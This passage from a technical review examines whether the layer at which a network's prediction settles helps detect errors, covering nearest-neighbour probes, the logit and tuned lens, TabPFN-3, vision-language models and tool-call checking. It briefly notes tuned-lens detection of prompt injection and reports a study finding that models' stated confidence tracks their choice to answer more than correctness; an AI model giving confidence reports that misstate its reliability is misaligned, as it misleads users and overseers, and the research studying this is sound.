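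Credibility does not depend on the order of the layers. Suppose all 75 of one image's neighbours at layer 1 have labels that differ from the final class, and none do at later layers. For another image, all 75 differ at layer 3 and none do at any other layer. Both images have a count of 75 and the same credibility, but the first prediction settles at layer 2 and the second at layer 4, so evidence for credibility is not automatically evidence for depth.

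Papernot and McDaniel argue that an image starts out in its correct class, so if a network misclassifies it, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong one. If this move were always visible in the image's neighbours, every error would show a change of class between layers, and all early-resolved predictions would be correct. The birds that networks misclassified as aeroplanes are a counterexample, because "aeroplane" was already the most common class among their neighbours in the earliest layers. The argument holds only where the first layers place an image among examples of its true class.

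In tests on shifted inputs, which were geometrically altered images and images from unfamiliar classes, credibility averaged below 10 per cent, compared with 20 to 50 per cent for the network's softmax confidence. This low figure is less impressive than it looks, because credibility is also low on familiar images. In a later replication on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it averaged 0.501 on ordinary test images, although the network classified 90 per cent of them correctly. Credibility is not the probability of being right, so it can't be compared directly with a softmax probability. The averages also don't show whether credibility separates right from wrong predictions that have the same softmax confidence.

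That replication comes from *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, in which Lehmann and Ebner replaced the neighbour search with clusters four years later. They compressed each layer's training activations to two dimensions, clustered them, and stored the mix of classes in each cluster. A new image falls into one cluster per layer. If no class is common to all of these clusters, the image's credibility is zero. Otherwise, its credibility is a weighted average over the layers, with more weight on the later ones, where the clusters are purer.

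Lehmann and Ebner also tested on shifted data, using unrelated datasets and images altered to fool the network. For a CIFAR-10 network, the strictest version of their score averaged 0.353 on ordinary test images and 0.150 on images of house numbers. The neighbour method averaged 0.526 and 0.221 on the same images. These results concern out-of-distribution detection and do not show whether the score identifies errors among familiar classes. The experiment also did not compare the score with softmax confidence.

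### Decision changes from layer to layer

*A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers* (Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz, 2025) describes a more direct test, using two scores computed from the neighbours at each layer. Decision Change records whether the neighbours' most common class differs from the one at the previous layer. Layer Uncertainty is the entropy of the neighbours' classes, so it is zero when they all agree.

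Each score gives one value per layer. The position of the last decision change is essentially the prediction depth, so Decision Change contains nearly the same information, along with a record of any earlier changes.

Font and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They used logistic regression to predict errors from the largest softmax probability, the two new scores, and combinations of them. The table gives AUROC and AUCPR for errors, in per cent.

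| Inputs to the error predictor | MNIST AUROC | MNIST AUCPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUCPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.03 | 33.96 | 71.33 | 55.50 |
| Decision Change | 83.67 | 25.10 | 71.13 | 55.71 |
| Layer Uncertainty | 92.55 | 24.75 | 72.30 | 56.37 |
| Both new scores | 92.81 | 26.76 | 73.49 | 57.56 |
| All three | 92.93 | 27.89 | 73.80 | 57.99 |

On CIFAR-10, Decision Change detected errors about as well as the softmax probability, and all three together did about 2.5 points better than the softmax probability on both measures. This is the best evidence that neighbours across layers can add information to confidence on unshifted images.

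On MNIST, adding the new scores raised AUROC by 2.9 points but lowered AUCPR by 6.1, and the softmax probability alone had the best AUCPR. The final comparison used a fifth of the 10,000 test images, and the network misclassified only 1.61 per cent of images, so the comparison included about 32 errors. Font and colleagues conclude that the combined scores improve error detection on MNIST, but their AUCPR figures contradict this.

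The CIFAR-10 result has other limits as evidence about depth. The network classified only 60.8 per cent of the images correctly, far fewer than current classifiers do, and its softmax may have been unusually uninformative. The experiment did not test softmax confidence and Decision Change together without Layer Uncertainty, so the gain may come from how mixed the neighbours are rather than from when the answer settles. The new scores also include the last layer, where neighbours may reflect information from the other logits that the largest probability leaves out. Font and colleagues tested no shifted data and left out-of-distribution detection to future work.

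Other scores use disagreement between layers without searching for neighbours. *Layer Ensembles* (2022) does this for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It attaches ten output heads to successive layers of one network, measures how much adjacent outputs overlap, and uses the area under the curve of these overlaps to detect poor segmentations. A low area often reflects disagreement in the early layers, so it resembles late resolution, but for a whole image.

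Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, derive a single score from intermediate activations and use it to detect errors, distribution shift and deliberate attacks. They report better results than existing methods on VGG16 and ViT-B/16, with much less computation. Because these comparisons evaluate each score separately, they don't show whether the new score adds information once the final logits are known, as the example of network B requires.

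### What a depth score costs

Final-layer confidence takes almost no extra computation, while prediction depth requires a neighbour search at every probe. For CIFAR-10, the first convolution of a standard VGG16 produces 65,536 numbers per image. Storing them for 50,000 training images takes about 13 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Comparing a new image with all of them takes about 3.3 billion multiplications, roughly ten times as many as the network needs to classify the image. Later layers are smaller, but each one probed adds another search.

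Lehmann and Ebner timed the neighbour method and their clusters on ordinary test images. These times per image are their totals divided by the number of images.

| Network trained on | Neighbours at each layer | Clusters at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 ms | 2.6 ms |
| SVHN | 45 ms | 3.1 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 74 ms | 17 ms |

Using clusters was 4 to 14 times faster and removed the need to keep the training activations. But clusters only roughly approximate an image's neighbourhood, so depth based on clusters could differ from depth based on neighbours. Font and colleagues say that their neighbour search slows predictions, and suggest approximate searches or a smaller set of stored examples.

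Linear heads need much less computation than nearest-neighbour depth. On ImageNet, each head of LogitDynamics multiplies 1,024 activations by weights for 1,000 classes, which takes about a million multiplications. Even 24 heads add well under 1 per cent to the computation of ViT-Large. The work is mainly in preparation, since a developer needs labelled images to train the heads and further images with known errors to train the predictor. Computation is therefore a strong objection to nearest-neighbour depth but not to stabilization depth with linear heads.

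The consistency score of Kalita and Singh needs seven passes through the network and made predictions 8 to 15 times slower, yet it ranked errors on unaltered images worse than MSP. Averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly moved copies of each image reached an AUROC of 0.939 on unaltered images across the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for MSP and 0.904 for the consistency score. This average needs only a few extra passes and no stored training activations. If a user can run those passes, a nearest-neighbour depth score would have to beat the average as well as MSP to justify its computation and storage.

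## Evidence from language, vision-language and tabular models

Nearly all the measurements of depth so far come from image classifiers. Depth is easier to measure in transformers, the network design behind current language models, because a developer can apply the model's own output step to any layer, without storing training activations. Researchers have done this for text, questions about images and rows of data tables. Most of them studied how the models arrive at an answer. Only a few tested whether the layers help to find wrong answers, and even fewer did so under a distribution shift.

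### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each layer adds an update to a running list of numbers:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the list that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is what the layer adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this output step early, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

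logit lens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020 for GPT-2, where its readings moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. It worked less well on other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability. Its probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

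One reason the logit lens can mislead is that later layers shift the logits on average. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that they raise the logit of "yes" by about 3 on every input. If a middle layer has logits of 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no", the logit lens returns "no", and the answer seems to change later. The same change would occur on every input with those middle-layer logits, so it doesn't indicate how difficult this one is.

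The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a matrix A_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ] W_U.

The constant replaces what the later layers usually add, and the matrix converts the layer's encoding into the one the output step uses. Belrose and colleagues fitted both to match the model's final probabilities instead of the true next token, so that training would not push the lens to learn things the model had not. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the lens's predictions were closer to the final output than those of the logit lens.

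This way of fitting creates a different problem for measuring depth. If a layer contains no information about the answer, the tuned lens can do no better than predict the model's average output. An input whose final answer is the most common one may then seem to resolve at the first layer, before the model has computed any evidence for it. A shift could make this worse if it causes the model to fall back on a default answer.

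The model can also change after a lens is fitted to it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared it with a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. The LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text and no worse on conversations with an assistant. Lenses therefore still seem to work after moderate changes to a model's weights. The comparison does not show how much worse both lenses get when the text itself changes.

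### One pass and many passes

In a language model, the top token at each layer replaces the predicted class, and the stabilization depth depends on the lens used to decode that token. These invented readings illustrate a single run of a six-layer model that answers "Paris".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the | the | Rome | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| Tuned lens | city | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |

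The depth is 5 with the logit lens and 2 with the tuned lens, although the model did exactly the same computation.

A language model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, so an answer of 50 tokens has 50 prediction depths, whereas an image classifier's single output has one. A developer can average the depths, take the largest, or use only the depth of the token that decides the answer, and each choice gives a different score.

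Stabilization depth concerns the layers within one pass, so early resolution in this sense is different from settling on an answer early in a written chain of reasoning. A model may state its answer in the second sentence, but the token that gives the answer could have settled at any layer. When the model repeats the answer at the end, it can copy it from its own text, so the last token may resolve at a shallow layer even if the question was hard. The same distinction applies when an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, fixes on a plan at its first step.

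Belrose and colleagues reported that a language model's predictions tended to settle in later layers for examples that took it many training steps to learn. Baldock and colleagues had found the same in image classifiers, so the link between depth and difficulty does not depend on images or on nearest-neighbour probes.

The second finding concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides text in an input to make a model ignore its instructions. The sequence of tuned-lens predictions could be used to detect these attacks, often with near-perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that the layers process anomalous inputs differently, but weaker evidence about prediction depth, because a detector given the whole sequence can use far more information than the layer at which the top token settled. Detecting an attack is also different from detecting an error, since a model may resist the injected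 text and reply correctly.

### Rows of a table

Gong and colleagues give the most detailed account of stabilization depth in transformers, based on a study of TabPFN-3 on 272 datasets. The model receives labelled rows from a table together with a new row, and predicts the new row's class without further training. Its output step compares the new row with the labelled ones and adds up the resulting weights for each class, much like a nearest-neighbour vote with learned distances. Gong and colleagues applied this step after each of the 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

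They sorted 105,801 predictions into five patterns, using the class at layers 9, 13 and 23 and the number of changes along the way.

| Pattern | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stable | Final class at layer 9, at most one change in all | 72.2% |
| Transient switch | Final class at layer 9, more than one change in all | 15.8% |
| Intermediate switch | Another class at layer 9, final class at layer 13 | 5.3% |
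| Late switch | The same wrong or right class at layers 9 and 13, another at the end | 5.8% |
| Multi-switch | A different class at each of the three layers | 1.0% |

The true label plays no part in these rules. Shifting the reference layers by one changed each share by less than a percentage point.

Harder datasets had a smaller share of early-stable predictions, 54.2 per cent in the hardest third against 86.3 per cent in the easiest. Across datasets, the rank correlation between average stabilization depth and error rate was 0.775. It fell to 0.361 when Gong and colleagues measured difficulty relative to a baseline that always guesses the most common class. One likely reason is that some tables consist mostly of one class, so a model can settle on that class immediately and usually be right without learning much about the row.

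Individual rows show a similar trend. For each row, Gong and colleagues divided the distance to the nearest row of another class by the distance to the nearest row of the same class. A ratio below 1 means that the closest row has a different label, so copying its label would give the wrong answer. The ratio was above 1 for more than three-quarters of early-stable rows, with a median of 1.52. It was below 1 for nearly three-quarters of multi-switch rows, with a median of 0.81. Copying the closest row's label would therefore also give the right answer for most early-stable rows.

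Gong and colleagues report accuracy by this ratio and by layer, and do not compare the five patterns directly. Their figures still allow a rough estimate. The class at layer 9 differed from the final class in the last three patterns, or 12.1 per cent of predictions. On 72 of the datasets, average accuracy rose from 84.8 per cent at layer 9 to 87.4 per cent at the end. If *a* is the share where only layer 9 is right and *b* the share where only the final layer is, then

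b − a = 2.6 and a + b ≤ 12.1, so b ≤ 7.35.

The final answer was therefore right for at most 61 per cent of the predictions that differed from layer 9's (7.35 of 12.1), and for at least 91 per cent of the rest. These figures could be off because they combine accuracies from 72 datasets with shares from all 272. But the predictions that differed would still be less accurate than the rest as long as they made up more than 3.5 per cent of the total. The more accurate group also includes some transient switches that settled late.

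This agrees with what Baldock and colleagues found on images, and like their result it comes from unshifted data. It doesn't establish whether the final probabilities already identify the same errors. In TabPFN-3, later layers keep changing those probabilities after the predicted class has settled. Between layers 13 and 23, calibration error fell on 57 of 60 datasets. A model may therefore settle on an answer early while its confidence in that answer is still becoming better calibrated. Final-layer confidence includes this later improvement, which prediction depth cannot capture.

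In some tests, Gong and colleagues added noise to labels and features to compare the full model with a version that repeats a single layer. Those tests do not show whether predictions that stabilize in early layers remain more accurate on noisy tables.

### Noisy images and changing answers

Vision-language models take both an image and text as input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three of these models to say in one word whether an image contained a given object. They added increasing amounts of blur or random noise to the images and used a tuned lens to track the probability of "yes" through the layers.

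On everyday photographs, the answer flipped between "yes" and "no" more often as the noise grew stronger, for all three types of noise. Flips were also more common when the object was a minor part of the scene. In both cases, the predictions took longer to converge. Depth therefore responds to degraded and difficult input, which it must do to be useful under such a shift.

Fedzechkina and colleagues counted flips by noise level and by salience, but not separately for correct and incorrect answers. Their counts are not sufficient to show that flips indicate errors, because flips could be more common in noisy images than in clean ones without being more common in wrong answers than in right ones among the noisy images.

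Noise tended to turn "yes" into "no", and middle layers often kept a high probability of "yes" under heavy noise. A late change to "no" is an error if the object is present, so late resolution would correctly raise suspicion, but the same change corrects a mistake if the object is absent. On synthetic scenes where the object was always present, strong noise drove accuracy towards zero, so a model that answers "no" for every noisy image can look consistent while always being wrong.

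Fedzechkina and colleagues fitted the lens on ordinary text and then applied it to questions about images, so some of the early flips could reflect inaccurate lens readings of unfamiliar activations. Such errors would explain why flips increased with noise only if noise also made the readings worse, which is possible.

Their main experiment bears more directly on whether layers add information to the final output. They trained linear probes on different parts of the model to estimate how much noise an image contained. The table gives the mean squared error on the synthetic scenes, where the baseline is 1 and lower is better.

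| Input to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| An equal number of final logits | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Most of the layers' large apparent advantage over the two final logits disappears when the probe is given as many final logits as there are layer readings (between 60 and 90). On photographs, the layers kept a modest lead in two of the three models (0.09 against 0.18 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.20 against 0.27 in LLaVA-7B). The probes estimated noise, not errors, so they do not show how much of the layers' information about errors is also in the final logits.

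### Layers as a check on tool calls

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, tested whether a language model's layers can be used to detect errors in tool calls, where the model writes a command for another program, such as a weather service. A wrong command can do damage, so a system needs a way to detect which commands to hold back. Their starting idea, which is close to early resolution, was that a command that took shape gradually over the second half of the layers may deserve more trust than one that changed drastically in the last few.

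MICE uses the logit lens to decode a string from each layer, then uses a separate language model to measure how similar each string is to the final command. A classifier combines these similarities with the model's raw confidence, the product of the probabilities of the relevant tokens, to estimate the chance that the command is correct. The paper's examples suggest why MICE would have failed if it had used stabilization depth rather than similarity. The first two-thirds of the layers produced apparently random strings, and even the second-to-last layer's command differed from the final one. If a whole command counts as settled only when every token matches, almost all commands settle at the last layer and get the same score.

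To judge the estimates, Subramani and colleagues gave 1 point for running a correct command, −k for running a wrong one and 0 for running nothing. The best policy is to run a command when its estimated probability of being correct exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 0.9 when k = 9. The table gives the average score over thresholds from 0 to 1, on 750 test commands for 50 tools.

| Estimate | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
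|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.001 | −0.127 | −0.458 |
| Confidence alone, logistic regression | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layers alone, random forest | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Layers and confidence, random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| The same, on tools absent from its training | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Most of the improvement over raw confidence came from recalibration. In Llama 3 8B, fitting a logistic regression to raw confidence alone raised the score from 0.001 to 0.120, and adding the layers with a random forest raised it to 0.144. Adding the layers improved the score more in the other two models, by about 0.04 in each.

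In the ablations, adding the layers to confidence raised the score of logistic regression by only 0.005, 0.007 and 0.016 in the three models. A random forest given only confidence scored 0.003 in Llama 3 8B, much worse than logistic regression, because a random forest handles a single input badly. Its low score therefore exaggerates how much the layers matter. The layers were useful mainly to a classifier that could combine them in complicated ways. Later layers generally helped more than early ones, and confidence was the most important single input to both kinds of classifier in Llama 3 8B.

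Even so, the layers alone did better than recalibrated confidence in all three models, so they contained information that confidence lacked. The experiment had no baseline that used the full set of final logits, so it is uncertain whether those logits lacked this information too. LogitDynamics showed how much such a baseline can matter in tests on images.

Subramani and colleagues also tested the classifier under distribution shift by training it on 49 of the 50 tools and evaluating it on the remaining one, with each tool held out in turn. Its advantage over recalibrated confidence disappeared, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. With an error penalty of nine, the random forest's scores were slightly negative for all three models (−0.016, −0.008 and −0.068), so holding back every command would have been better.

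The comparison somewhat favors the recalibrated confidence, which was fitted on examples of all 50 tools. Holding each tool out of both methods would show whether the layers still help. The drop also suggests that part of the original gain may have come from identifying the tool. The random forest could have used the similarities between strings to infer which tool a command was for and learned which tools the model tends to get wrong, which would not help with a new tool.

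### Standing by an answer and being right

Gong and colleagues use "commitment" to mean that a prediction's class has stopped changing between layers, whereas *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses it to mean a model's choice to give a user its answer instead of saying "I don't know".

Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. He then showed them their answers in a separate prompt and had them choose whether to give each one or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, he trained two linear probes at every layer on activations from just after the answer, before the second prompt. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted whether the model would later give it or abstain.

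The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66 by layer 30 and then levelled off, while the decision probe reached about 0.94 at layer 38. Some difference is unsurprising, since the decision depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. For comparison, Kumaran combined the model's two stated confidence ratings with the probability of its answer token. This combination predicted correctness about as well as the best layers did, but its AUROC for the decision was about 0.12 lower. In that model and task, the linear probes therefore added a lot of information about what the model would do beyond these confidence measures, but almost none about whether it was right.

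In models that answer without written reasoning, the probability of the answer token also predicted correctness better than the stated ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. When Kumaran removed from one type of rating everything it shared with this probability, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This pattern, which held under a more neutral prompt, makes it less likely that the model abstains simply because ratings that track correctness have fallen below a cut-off.

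None of this work measures stabilization depth, and Kumaran trained and tested the probes on the same set of questions. But it suggests how early resolution could mislead in language models. An answer that settles early and never changes could reflect the model's tendency to give that answer rather than abstain, and a detector trained to recognise that tendency would accept wrong answers given with confidence. Measuring depth, correctness and abstention on the same questions would show whether this happens.

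In models that write out their reasoning first, even the token probability was less dependable, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than it did in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's explanation is that the uncertainty is spread over the written reasoning and hardly shows at the answer token. A stabilization depth measured at that token would probably miss that uncertainty too, because much of the computation that determines the answer happened in earlier passes.
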